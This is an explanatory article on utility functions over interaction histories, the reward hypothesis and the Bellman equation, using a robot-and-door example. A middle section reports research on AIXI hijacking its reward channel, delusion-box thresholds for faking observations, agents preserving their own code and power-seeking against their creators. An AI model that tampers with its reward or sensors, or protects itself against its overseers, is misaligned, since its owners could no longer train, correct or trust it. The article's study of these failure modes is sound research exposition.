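# Utility functions over interaction histories, and their decomposition into per-state rewards

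## Agents, histories, rewards and expected utility

In the theory of sequential decisions, an agent is anything that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a person running a household. Comparing two ways of behaving requires a measure of how well things went. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical signal, usually assigns a number to each moment and adds the numbers up. Decision theory, the older study of rational choice in economics and philosophy, starts from preferences between complete outcomes, which can span a whole life. A utility function over interaction histories applies the decision-theoretic approach to a learning agent by assigning one number to the whole sequence of its observations and actions.

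An agent can be judged by the individual states it passes through or by its whole history. Suppose a robot moves between a kitchen and a workshop at night. One owner wants it to spend as much of the night as possible in the workshop. A visitor who walked in at 3 a.m. could score that minute without knowing about any other. A second owner wants the robot to look into both rooms at least once before morning. If the visitor finds the robot in the kitchen, they can't tell how well it is doing without knowing where it has been, because it may have already checked the workshop or may have stayed in the kitchen all night.

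### Histories and the rules that generate them

Time runs in steps. At each step the robot observes which room it is in and then does one of two things, go or stay. A step, written x, is that pair of observation and action, for instance (kitchen, go). A history h is a finite sequence of steps, and ε is the empty history. A dot joins the pieces: x·h puts step x before h, and h·x puts it after. (Conventions differ. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, put the action first and the observation second, and other authors record a state, an action and the next state. This is bookkeeping.)

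Two rules generate a history between them. The environment, e, gives a probability for each next observation, given everything so far. The policy, π, gives a probability for each action, given everything so far and the newest observation. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, get the probability of a whole history by multiplying the two together, step after step:

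P(o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ) = ∏ᵢ e(oᵢ | o₁, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) · π(aᵢ | o₁, a₁, …, oᵢ)

Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen, and the door between the rooms jams one time in ten, which leaves the robot where it was. Its policy is to go whenever it is in the kitchen and to stay once it reaches the workshop. Over three steps this can turn out in only three ways:

| History | Probability |
|---|---|
| (kitchen, go) (workshop, stay) (workshop, stay) | 0.9 |
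| (kitchen, go) (kitchen, go) (workshop, stay) | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| (kitchen, go) (kitchen, go) (kitchen, go) | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

Decision theorists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery. The table is a lottery over histories. The policy "always go" gives the robot a different lottery, in which the most likely sequence of rooms is kitchen, workshop, kitchen. Once the environment is fixed, choosing a policy amounts to choosing a lottery over histories.

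### States, rewards and returns

Whole histories are hard to predict from because they get longer with every step. A state is a summary of the past that is enough to predict what follows each action, and such a summary is said to have the Markov property. If the door jams one time in ten whatever happened before, the current room is a state. If every jam bends the hinge and makes the next jam more likely, the state must also include the number of jams so far. Whether the Markov property holds therefore depends more on the summary than on the world. Some theories can't assume such a summary is available. Wyeth and Hutter, for example, study agents meant to succeed across a vast range of environments, so they work with histories throughout.

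A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) call the same object without the reward a controlled Markov process. The separate term helps distinguish how the world changes from what anyone wants from it.

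The reward, in its usual Markov form, is a number r(x) for each step that depends on that step alone. The return is the sum of the rewards along a history, usually discounted:

r(x₁) + γ·r(x₂) + γ²·r(x₃) + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0, only the present reward counts. If γ is below 1, an infinite sequence of bounded rewards has a finite discounted sum. For example, a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ). The return can also be written recursively, as the present reward plus γ times the return from the next step onward.

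The first owner's preferences fit this form. Suppose each step in the workshop gives a reward of 1, each step in the kitchen gives 0, and γ is one half. The three histories in the table then have returns of 3/4, 1/4 and 0, and the expected return is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.6975. Under "always go", the expected return falls to 0.495 because the robot keeps leaving the room where its owner wants it.

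For the second owner, let a history be worth 1 if the robot saw both rooms and 0 if it didn't. Both policies have an expected utility of 0.99, since each fails only when the door jams twice in a row. The obvious reward, 1 for each step in the workshop, misrepresents this owner's preferences. It rewards every look into the workshop, not just the first, so it favors one policy over the other even though the owner is indifferent between them.

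The door hasn't changed, so knowing the current room is still enough to predict the rest of the night as well as possible, but the room leaves out something the second owner cares about. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) builds a theory on this separation between prediction and preference. A person's preferences may shift with wealth or habits, so the entire past can matter to the choice even where the physical state is Markov.

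### Four conditions on preference

We have not yet explained where the numbers come from. An owner may well know which of two nights went better without having a number in mind for either. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that the numbers follow from preferences between lotteries, provided the preferences meet certain conditions. The modern textbook version has four conditions, which differ slightly from the originals, as Stefánsson points out in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Below, A ≽ B means that lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, and A ~ B means that each is at least as good as the other.

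*Completeness* requires that, for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana meets this requirement, since indifference is a judgment, but someone who has no idea how to compare them doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives a harder comparison, between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. It isn't obvious that a reasonable person must have a ranking of these. Completeness is even more demanding for histories, because the robot's owner has to rank nights that this robot, with this door, could never have.

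*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The standard defence is the money pump. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and who starts with coffee, will pay a penny to swap it for tea, another to swap the tea for cocoa, and a third to swap the cocoa for coffee. They end up with the drink they started with and three fewer pennies, and the same trades can be repeated.

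*Independence* requires that, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C. Here pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh illustrate this with a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at. If it came up heads, the prize is C whatever one chose, so the choice between A and B matters only if it came up tails. A person who prefers apples to bananas should therefore also prefer "apple on tails, chocolate on heads" to "banana on tails, chocolate on heads".

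Many people violate the independence axiom. The economist Maurice Allais found the famous case in 1953. In a version with a hundred numbered tickets, the first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing otherwise, and many of the same people prefer the 33 tickets at $2,500. The second pair is the first pair with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets in both options. No utility function can fit both answers. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first answer requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.33·u($2,500), while the second requires the opposite.

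Leonard Savage, one of the founders of expected utility theory, gave the pair of answers that the theory rules out and then, according to Stefánsson, reasoned that he should change them. Others say the outcomes are badly described, because getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 includes a disappointment that plain bad luck does not. Histories make this reply easy to state, since a history can record the offer and the refusal along with the payout. Still others, including Stefánsson, think the two answers are rational as they stand and that independence is too demanding.

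*Continuity* requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some probability p the mixture pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B. This means that a small enough chance of even a terrible outcome can be outweighed. People often object when C is their own death and A is a gain of ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the same people will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they have dropped, thereby accepting a small risk of death for ten dollars.

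Stefánsson adds a fifth condition, which most presentations leave unstated, that only the final probabilities of a gamble matter, not the number of stages. A prize for tossing three heads in a row is then as good as the same prize for drawing the one yellow ball among eight, since each has a one-in-eight chance. Anyone who enjoys the suspense of the coin tosses for its own sake violates this condition.

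### What the theorem delivers, and what it leaves out

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries satisfy the four conditions if and only if some function u assigns each outcome a number such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under A as under B. Any other function that represents the same preferences in this way has the form a·u + b, where a > 0.

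The proof constructs u from preferences between gambles. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then find the gamble between those two that is exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. Continuity guarantees that there is one. If it gives Cardiff with probability 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the two scales agree on every choice. Changing the scale preserves the relative sizes of the differences between utilities, so Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on both. A utility of 7 means nothing on its own, and Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, extend the point to rewards, whose numbers have meaning only through the preferences they represent.

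The theorem does not restrict what an outcome can be. Bowling and colleagues take finite histories as outcomes and distributions over finitely many of them as lotteries, and the theorem then gives a utility u(h) for every history h. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead assumes such a function, with values between 0 and 1, without deriving it from the axioms.

This result does not involve rewards. The theorem treats histories as separate outcomes, so even if two histories differ only in their last step, the utility of one does not constrain the utility of the other. The robot has four possible steps (two rooms, two actions), so there are 4¹⁰ possible ten-step histories, a little over a million. The four axioms allow each history to have its own utility, whereas a Markov reward with a fixed discount factor γ must determine all of these utilities from four reward values and γ.

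The difference also affects behaviour. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh observe that under the four axioms alone, the best decision will in general depend on the agent's entire past. The second owner's robot is a mild case. When it is in the kitchen with one move left, it should try the door if it hasn't yet seen the workshop. Otherwise, all moves are equally good.

### The reward hypothesis

Reinforcement learning mostly assumes that the four numbers and γ are enough. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist and a founder of the field, stated this assumption explicitly in 2004 as what is now called the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a received scalar signal, the reward. The million separate numbers are unnecessary if the hypothesis is right. Otherwise, some goals can't be passed on to a reward-maximising learner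 without distortion, however carefully someone designs the reward. Bowling and colleagues pair the hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Together, these imply that solving reinforcement learning would be enough for building AI.

Researchers disagree about the reward hypothesis. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list it as one of the three dogmas. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, argue that scalar Markov rewards cannot express certain natural classes of task, including multi-objective and risk-averse tasks. Bowling and colleagues ask which preferences the hypothesis holds for, rather than affirming or rejecting it.

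Part of the disagreement is about what may count as a reward. Bowling and colleagues point out that under the four axioms the hypothesis is trivially true if the reward can depend on the whole past. The reward for step x after history h can then be the change in utility, u(h·x) − u(h). Without discounting, these changes add up to the utility of the full history minus the constant u(ε). For the second owner, this reward is 1 at the step when the robot first sees its second room and 0 at every other step. This is a valid reward signal, but computing it requires memory of earlier steps, and in general can require memory of the whole history.

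So the hypothesis is a substantive claim only if rewards must be Markov, and the four axioms are too weak to guarantee a Markov reward. That requires a further condition, roughly that adding the same past to every possible future does not change how the futures are ranked. The second owner's preferences satisfy all four axioms but violate this condition, because the owner prefers the next step to be in the workshop if the last was in the kitchen, and in the kitchen if the last was in the workshop.

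## Utility functions defined on whole histories

One of the robot's owners can score it room by room, but the other has to score the night as a whole. Writers on agents use "utility" for both kinds of score, and for a third kind that lies between them. What a utility maximiser will do often depends on which kind the writer means.

### Three meanings of "utility"

A *state utility* scores the world as it is at one moment, such as which room a robot is in and how charged its battery is, regardless of how it got that way. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *Utility versus Reward function* (2018) described a case where the history matters. Of two possible worlds, the second is better, but moving to it from the first means killing everyone and replacing them with different, happier people. Under a state utility that ranks the second world higher, the move is an improvement. Anyone who thinks the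 move is wrong needs a utility that also depends on what happened before.

A *running utility* scores the history so far at every step, and the agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores. Ring and Orseau define all their agents this way in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). If hₖ is the first k steps of a history, the total is w₁·u(h₁) + w₂·u(h₂) + w₃·u(h₃) + …, where the weights set how much each future step counts.

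A *complete-history utility* assigns one number to an entire finished history. Chess players score games this way, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, however many pieces are left. Game theorists do the same when they assign utilities to the terminal histories of a game. *Consequentialism in Dynamic Games* describes this practice as an implicit commitment to judging acts solely by their possible consequences. The utility function u in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is also a complete-history utility when the outcomes are histories.

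A running utility and a complete-history utility are easy to confuse because the same sentence can describe both. An example is "1 if the robot has seen both rooms, otherwise 0" over a ten-step night. As a complete-history utility, it gives 1 whether the robot sees its second room at step 2 or step 10. As a running utility with equal weights, it gives 9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it rewards speed even though the owner didn't intend that. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent avoids this repeated reward by scoring 1 only at the step when it reaches the goal, which it can do at most once. Its weights halve with each step of delay, so it still favors speed, but by design.

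Over a fixed number of steps, either kind can be converted into the other. The weighted sum of running scores gives a single number for the complete history. The opposite direction takes more work if u is defined only for complete nights. Armstrong picks any default policy and calculates, after each step, the expected utility if the agent followed the default from then on. The reward for the step is the change in that expectation. Suppose the default is to stay put, the night has three steps, and the robot starts in the kitchen. Under the default it would never see the workshop, so the expected utility starts at 0. If the robot chooses "go", the door opens with probability 0.9, so the expectation rises to 0.9 and the reward is 0.9. If the next observation is the workshop, the reward is another 0.1. If the door jammed and the robot now stays put, the reward is −0.9. The rewards add up to the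 night's utility, 1 or 0, but they need not be Markov.

The conversion can fail if the interaction has no last step. Let u be 1 if the agent chooses action a forever and 0 if it ever chooses b, and let the default be always to choose b. Whatever the agent has done so far, switching to the default makes the expected utility 0, so every reward is 0. An agent that maximises these rewards has no reason to choose a, although choosing a forever has utility 1. Armstrong adds that even the finite result assumes an agent that computes every expectation exactly. He suggests that, in practice, a utility function is more useful when the designer knows which outcomes are ideal, and a reward function is more useful when the designer knows which local moves are good.

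### Planning backwards from the end

An agent can plan with any complete-history utility without a reward. Suppose the interaction lasts n steps. Write V(h) for the expected utility of history h if the agent acts as well as possible from then on. Then

V(h) = u(h), if h has n steps,

V(h) = Σₒ e(o | h) · maxₐ V(h·(o, a)), if h is shorter.

The calculation starts with the complete histories and works backwards. It averages over the possible observations at each observation step and selects the best action at each action step.

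For an example, suppose the owner who wants both rooms checked also likes to find the robot near its charger, which is in the kitchen. A night of four steps is worth 2 if the robot saw both rooms, plus 1 if its last observation is the kitchen. The robot starts in the kitchen, and the door jams one time in ten. The last action comes too late to matter, so the calculation begins with the choice after the third observation:

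| Situation at the third observation | Value of "go" | Value of "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, workshop already seen | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 | 3 |
| Kitchen, workshop not yet seen | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 | 1 |
| Workshop | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 | 2 |

The best values are therefore 3, 1.9 and 2.9, and they replace u at the step before. If the second observation is the workshop, "go" is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 2.99 and "stay" is worth 2.9. If it is the kitchen, "go" is worth 0.9 × 2.9 + 0.1 × 1.9 = 2.8 and "stay" is worth 1.9. At the first observation, "go" is worth 0.9 × 2.99 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 2.971, against 2.8 for "stay", so the robot should try the door at once. In the kitchen at the third observation, it should stay if it has seen the workshop and try the door again if it hasn't, which a rule based only on the room and the time can't do.

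The method works for any u, but it can take a lot of computation. The robot's million or so ten-step histories become more than a trillion at twenty steps. Working backwards is still far better than comparing policies one at a time, because over ten steps the agent may have to choose at 699,050 different points, which gives 2 to the power 699,050 deterministic policies. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI Safety* that the classical picture of agents has a serious drawback, because it assumes they can maximise over an exponentially large space of trajectories. For the owner who only counts steps in the workshop, the same calculation needs one value for each room at each step, which is twenty values over ten steps.

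### Why replace the reward

Much of the work on history-based utilities grew out of AIXI, which Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI is an idealised reinforcement learner that no computer can run exactly. It treats every program that could be generating its inputs as a hypothesis and discards those that don't reproduce the history so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^−n, where n is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count for more. Each input contains an observation and a reward, and AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected sum of rewards under these weights.

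AIXI already plans over whole histories and doesn't assume that the latest observation is a state, so replacing r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ with another function u(h) is a small change to the formula. The main reason to make this change is that the reward comes from outside the agent.

Suppose the owner rewards the robot by pressing a button in the hall. A robot that plans to maximise the signal is planning for button presses, which it could get by checking the rooms or by wedging the button down with a chair leg. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users couldn't train it to do what they wanted. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) treats it as settled that AIXI can't be made to solve arbitrary tasks, because it eventually degenerates into hijacking its reward. Wyeth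 and Hutter generalise AIXI for a similar reason. They suggest that an AIXI that maximises expected returns would arguably seek power even at the expense of its creators, whatever kind of reward they chose to give.

Ring and Orseau worked out when the takeover happens by putting a device, the delusion box, between the agent and the rest of the environment. Each action has two parts. One part goes to the environment, and the other is a small program that the box applies to the next observation before the agent receives it. The program initially leaves observations unchanged, but the agent may replace it with any other.

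A reinforcement learner can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that it has such a box, and let r̄ be the reward per step that it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than P. Not using it is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if we assume full reward in every world without a box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when P > 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is two thirds if r̄ is 0.5 and about 91% if r̄ is 0.9, so a higher r̄ delays the agent's use of the box but doesn't prevent it.

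Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's own code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the optimal reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact. This is because an intact agent can always use the delusion box to give itself full reward, so it only has to preserve its code.

The case against AIXI's reward channel is made in "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than in theorems, and it applies to agents that plan to maximise the reward signal, as AIXI does by definition. Levine warns that agents trained with a reward often don't pursue reward, especially in conditions unlike those of their training. The case is therefore strong for AIXI, but it doesn't settle what a trained network will do.

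### False observations and model-based utilities

A utility over histories removes the button, but the agent can still fool its sensors. If the owner's utility is 1 whenever the robot's camera has shown both rooms, the robot can tape a photograph of the workshop in front of the lens instead of going there.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has this weakness because its utility depends only on the sequence of observations. Suppose the agent assigns probability P to the box existing, and that faking a satisfactory sequence takes k steps while earning it honestly takes l steps. With weights that halve at each step, faking is worth at least P·2⁻ᵏ and honest work is worth at most 2⁻ˡ, so the agent fakes once P exceeds 2 to the power k − l. If faking takes one step and the real job takes eleven, any probability above 1 in 1,024 is enough, which is a much lower threshold than the reinforcement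 learner's. The consequences are also worse, because the goal-seeker has to overwrite its observations and can no longer see the world as it is, whereas the reinforcement learner only needs to overwrite its reward.

They also consider an agent that scores a point each time it correctly predicts its next input. This agent programs the box to produce predictable inputs. Only their knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. Its utility rises as the history rules out more hypotheses about the world, and an input that the agent wrote rules out no hypotheses about the environment behind the box. This utility function doesn't help an owner who wants the rooms checked.

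The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a more general remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its history, and then computes utility from the model instead of from the observations. Levine's notation helps to show what this changes. Let z₁, z₂, … be the true states of the world, which the agent doesn't see, and let a trajectory τ record those states along with the observations and actions. The designer defines u on trajectories. Since the agent knows only its history h, it works with the average

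ū(h) = Σ_τ P(τ | h) · u(τ).

Suppose u(τ) is 1 if the robot was really in both rooms and 0 otherwise. After an ordinary trip through the door and a clear view of the workbench, the probability that the robot was in the workshop may be 0.99, so ū(h) is 0.99. If the history includes the robot taping up a photograph, the same view of the workbench is no evidence of a visit, so ū(h) is close to 0. The robot therefore has no reason to tape up the photograph. ū is still a utility function over histories of actions and observations, but unlike the goal-seeker's utility, it depends on the actions as well as the observations, and it uses observations only as evidence about the world.

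An obvious objection to model-based utility functions is that they need an accurate model. Hibbard replies, in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, that agents with bad models have simpler and more serious problems. In his example, if there is a pistol on the table and he models it as a hair dryer, he may shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair answer for models that predict badly, but it is less convincing for a model that predicts well but isn't organised the way the designer expected. The designer has to write u before the agent has learned anything, and some part of u has to identify "the workshop" in whatever model the agent ends up with. That may be difficult, because a model can forecast camera images very well without having any part that clearly corresponds to the workshop.

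The same difficulty is clearest when u takes the environment's program as input. A program q and a sequence of actions determine everything that happens, including events the agent never observes. AIXI already sums over programs, so the designer can replace the rewards in that sum with U(q, a₁, …, aₙ). The agent then gains nothing by taping up a photograph, since the photograph changes its observations but not the events that U scores. But the designer now has to define U so that it identifies a checked workshop in any program.

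Another approach is to give the agent several candidate utility functions u₁, u₂, … instead of one fixed in advance. This agent, called a value learner, also has a rule for what counts as evidence for each candidate, and it maximises the average Σᵢ P(uᵢ | h)·uᵢ(h). The owner then has to specify only what counts as evidence of the goal, rather than state the goal precisely. However, the average is itself a single function of the history, which the agent's actions help determine. If one candidate is very easy to satisfy, the agent may be able to raise this average by producing evidence for it. Whether it can do so depends on the evidence rule, which the designer still has to get right.

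Wyeth and Hutter list earlier proposals to give AIXI other utility functions, from Alex Mennen and Hibbard in 2012 and Orseau in 2014. They write that Orseau suggested a wide class of these functions in a general setting but did not develop it rigorously. They define expected utility for any continuous utility function and prove that an optimal policy exists. Continuity roughly means that sufficiently distant steps make almost no difference to the total utility. Their agents can do without rewards, and their framework covers histories that break off early as well as both the goal-seeker's utility and the model-based one. The framework allows a utility that the agent can't satisfy by fooling itself, but leaves it to the designer to choose one.

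### The triviality argument

If u can be any function of the history, it can fit any behaviour at all. Take any deterministic policy π, however pointless, and define

u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π picks at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 with certainty, and no history has a utility above 1, so π maximises expected utility. This holds in every environment, because the definition of the utility function doesn't depend on the environment. The only other optimal policies are those that differ from π only at points the agent never reaches. Any other policy has some chance of taking an action that π wouldn't, and its expected utility is 1 minus that chance.

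We can construct a reward function the same way, giving +1 for each action that the policy π would pick and −1 for any other. With a discount factor γ below 1, following π forever gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. If π depends only on the current state, this reward is Markov. So we learn very little about a policy from knowing that it is optimal for some Markov reward.

The expected utility of a randomised policy is an average of the expected utilities of the deterministic policies it mixes, so it can equal the highest of these but never exceed it. We can describe an agent that flips a coin as a utility maximiser, but only if its utility function gives the same expected utility to the options it flips the coin over.

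AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah used the triviality argument to dispute the common argument that a very capable AI must maximise expected utility, and must therefore pursue goals in the way that makes a badly specified goal dangerous. That argument rests on coherence arguments, such as the money pump, which are meant to show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* condenses Shah's reply into two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising some utility function therefore doesn't make an agent goal-directed. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature maximises the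 function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does.

Whether a money pump shows irrationality depends on what counts as an outcome. Someone who keeps paying to swap one hot drink for another, and ends up back with the first, looks irrational if the outcomes are drinks and money. If the outcomes are histories, this person may like cycling through the drinks and be willing to pay for it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow this preference, because they require consistency between choices among lotteries, and a single sequence of trades shows only which history someone chose from those available.

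### What would make the claim less trivial

One reply is to limit what u can depend on. If u depends only on the final drink and the final number of pennies, and more pennies are better, no u fits the circular trader. A weaker limit, which lets u depend only on observations, still excludes some behaviour. Suppose the robot has another action, a gentle push on the door, which gets it into the workshop half the time. "Go" gets it there nine times in ten, and "stay" never does. On a night with one move left, a robot that cares only about which rooms it sees should choose "go" if it would rather see the workshop and "stay" if it would rather not, so the gentle push is never the single best action. A robot that always pushes gently must be indifferent between the rooms or care about something other than what it sees, such as pushing gently.

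The restriction also changes which actions most utility functions favour. Suppose that at the first of ten steps the robot can burn out its motor and camera. If it keeps them working, it can choose its room freely at each of the nine remaining steps, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of observations. Burning them out leaves only one sequence, nine blank images. If we draw a utility at random for each sequence, burning them out is best with probability 1/513, so almost every such utility function favours keeping the robot working. If only the last observation counts, there are three possibilities (kitchen, workshop or blank) and the probability is 1/3. If u also depends on the actions, and the broken robot keeps issuing commands that have no effect, there are 512 histories with a working robot and 512 with a broken one. The probability is then 1/2, so we can't predict whether a robot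 with a random utility function will protect itself.

These figures show that "it maximises a utility over histories" can be a strong claim or an empty one, depending on whether the histories include actions. They don't estimate what a real system would do, because nobody chooses a goal by drawing a million random numbers. Restricting u to observations also gives the agent a reason to tape up the photograph. And the restriction achieves nothing in an environment where every action leaves its own visible trace, because the observations then reveal the actions and the original trick works again.

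Another reply is to require u to be simple. The trivial utility function contains a complete copy of the policy, so it can't predict anything beyond what we already know from the policy. For an irregular policy over ten steps, that copy may have to list an action for each of 699,050 situations. "Count the steps in the workshop" is one short sentence, and we can use it to predict what the robot will do if the door jams, someone moves the furniture, or the kitchen catches fire. Calling an agent a maximiser is informative when a short utility function fits its behaviour in many situations, including new ones.

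Requiring a simple utility function doesn't exclude the twitching creature, though, because "always twitch" is a short policy, which makes "1 if it always twitched" a short utility function. To exclude it, we need to combine the two replies and require a simple function of something other than the agent's own actions. The twitcher then fails the test unless its twitching reliably causes some outcome.

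Other critics accept the triviality argument but say it ignores how agents come to exist. The *Comment* on Shah's essay calls his argument technically sound but says it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour, and AI Impacts argues that there is a force towards such behaviour. Levine describes one possible source of this force. Circular preferences cost an agent money, so competition may gradually favour agents that look as if they maximise an objective, whether or not anyone designed them to. Reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, also scores their actions against an explicit reward. A history-based utility function that assigns high value to going round in circles is logically possible, but a training process that rewards results would tend to remove it.

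This seems right, and it makes the argument an empirical one. The conclusion that capable agents will pursue outcomes now rests on facts about markets and training methods. Those facts don't follow from the axioms, could have been different, and are partly under people's control. Shah's argument succeeds against anyone who relies on the theorem alone, but it doesn't weaken the empirical case.

Levine notes that, without further assumptions, no amount of behaviour is enough to identify an agent's utility function, because many pairings of a goal with a model of the world lead to the same actions. In Levine's example, a delivery drone sets a pizza down in traffic. The drone may have the goal of delivering pizza and a map that mislabels the highway as the address, or it may have a perfect map and the goal of putting pizza on highways.

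Knowing an agent's utility function makes it easier to infer its beliefs from its choices. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments and is scored on whether it cures the patient. A hidden variable determines which treatment works, and an experimenter sets the probability that it takes one of its two values. As the experimenter raises that probability, an optimal agent switches treatments at the point where their expected utilities are equal. Since the experimenter knows the utility function, the switching point gives an equation for the agent's implicit beliefs about how well the treatments work. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a general version of this result. For almost all decision problems of a certain kind, a causal model of everything that affects an agent's utility can be recovered from its choices if it responds optimally to every such intervention. Their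 method requires the utility function as an input.

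## Splitting total utility into a present reward and the rest

Reinforcement learning avoids giving every history its own number by assuming that the utility of a history has two parts, a reward for the first step and a discounted utility for everything after it:

u(x·h) = r(x) + γ·u(h), with u(ε) = 0.

This equation relies on three assumptions. The reward r(x) depends only on step x. The u on the right is the same function as the u on the left, so a continuation has the same utility it would have if nothing had come before it. Finally, γ is a constant that doesn't depend on what happened at x.

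If h is empty, the equation reduces to u(x) = r(x), so the reward for a step is just the utility of a one-step history. For longer histories, we can apply the equation again to what remains:

u(x₁·x₂·x₃) = r(x₁) + γ·u(x₂·x₃) = r(x₁) + γ·r(x₂) + γ²·r(x₃).

Suppose the rewards are 2, 0 and 5, and γ is 0.9. Adding the discounted rewards from first to last gives a utility of 2 + 0.9·0 + 0.81·5 = 6.05. Starting from the end instead, we get 5 for the last step, 0 + 0.9·5 = 4.5 for the last two, and 2 + 0.9·4.5 = 6.05 for all three. The backward calculation needs no powers of γ, because each multiplication discounts all the later rewards at once. The order of the rewards matters, since reversing them to 5, 0 and 2 would give 6.62.

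Researchers often assume this form without arguing for it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) starts from a designer's preferences over infinite trajectories and represents them by a reward for each state and a discount factor, so that one trajectory is better than another exactly when its return is higher. This representation works only for preferences that meet further conditions. The main one is that a shared past doesn't change the ranking of possible futures.

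### The Bellman equation

An agent choosing an action doesn't know which continuation it will get, so it has to work with expected utility. Let vₙ(s) be the expected utility of the next n steps if the agent starts in state s and follows a policy π that looks only at the current state. Write X for the first step and H for the n − 1 steps after it, both of which are random. Then

vₙ(s) = E[u(X·H)]

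= E[r(X) + γ·u(H)]

= E[r(X)] + γ·E[u(H)]

= Σₐ π(a | s) · [r(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · vₙ₋₁(s′)].

The second line uses the additive decomposition. The third uses the linearity of expectation, which means that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even if the terms depend on each other, and that a constant factor can move outside the expectation. This requires γ to be constant. If it varied with the first step, it would have to stay inside the expectation.

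The last line averages in stages, first over the action and then over the next state s′. Replacing the expected utility of the continuation with vₙ₋₁(s′) requires two more properties. The route to s′ doesn't affect what happens next, because s′ is a Markov state and the policy depends only on the current state. It also doesn't affect the utility of a given continuation, because u(H) doesn't depend on the steps before H.

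This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For an agent that acts as well as possible, it becomes

v*ₙ(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · v*ₙ₋₁(s′)].

The maximum relies on γ being nonnegative. A better continuation then never lowers the total, so the best plan for n steps can always end with the best plan for the remaining n − 1.

Take the owner who wants the robot in the workshop, with the same rewards, door and γ = ½ as before. The best actions are to stay in the workshop and to go if in the kitchen:

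| Steps left | Value in the workshop | Value in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 + ½·1 = 1.5 | ½·(0.9·1 + 0.1·0) = 0.45 |
| 3 | 1 + ½·1.5 = 1.75 | ½·(0.9·1.5 + 0.1·0.45) = 0.6975 |

The final entry matches the expected return calculated earlier from the list of possible histories.

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation from two small programs. The first generates rewards by moving from state to state. The second combines them, starting from 0 and repeatedly adding the current reward to γ times the result for the rest. Both programs handle one step at a time, so they can be merged into a single recursion from states to values. Some other combining rules, such as keeping the largest discounted reward, lead to similar recursions.

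### Fewer numbers and earlier feedback

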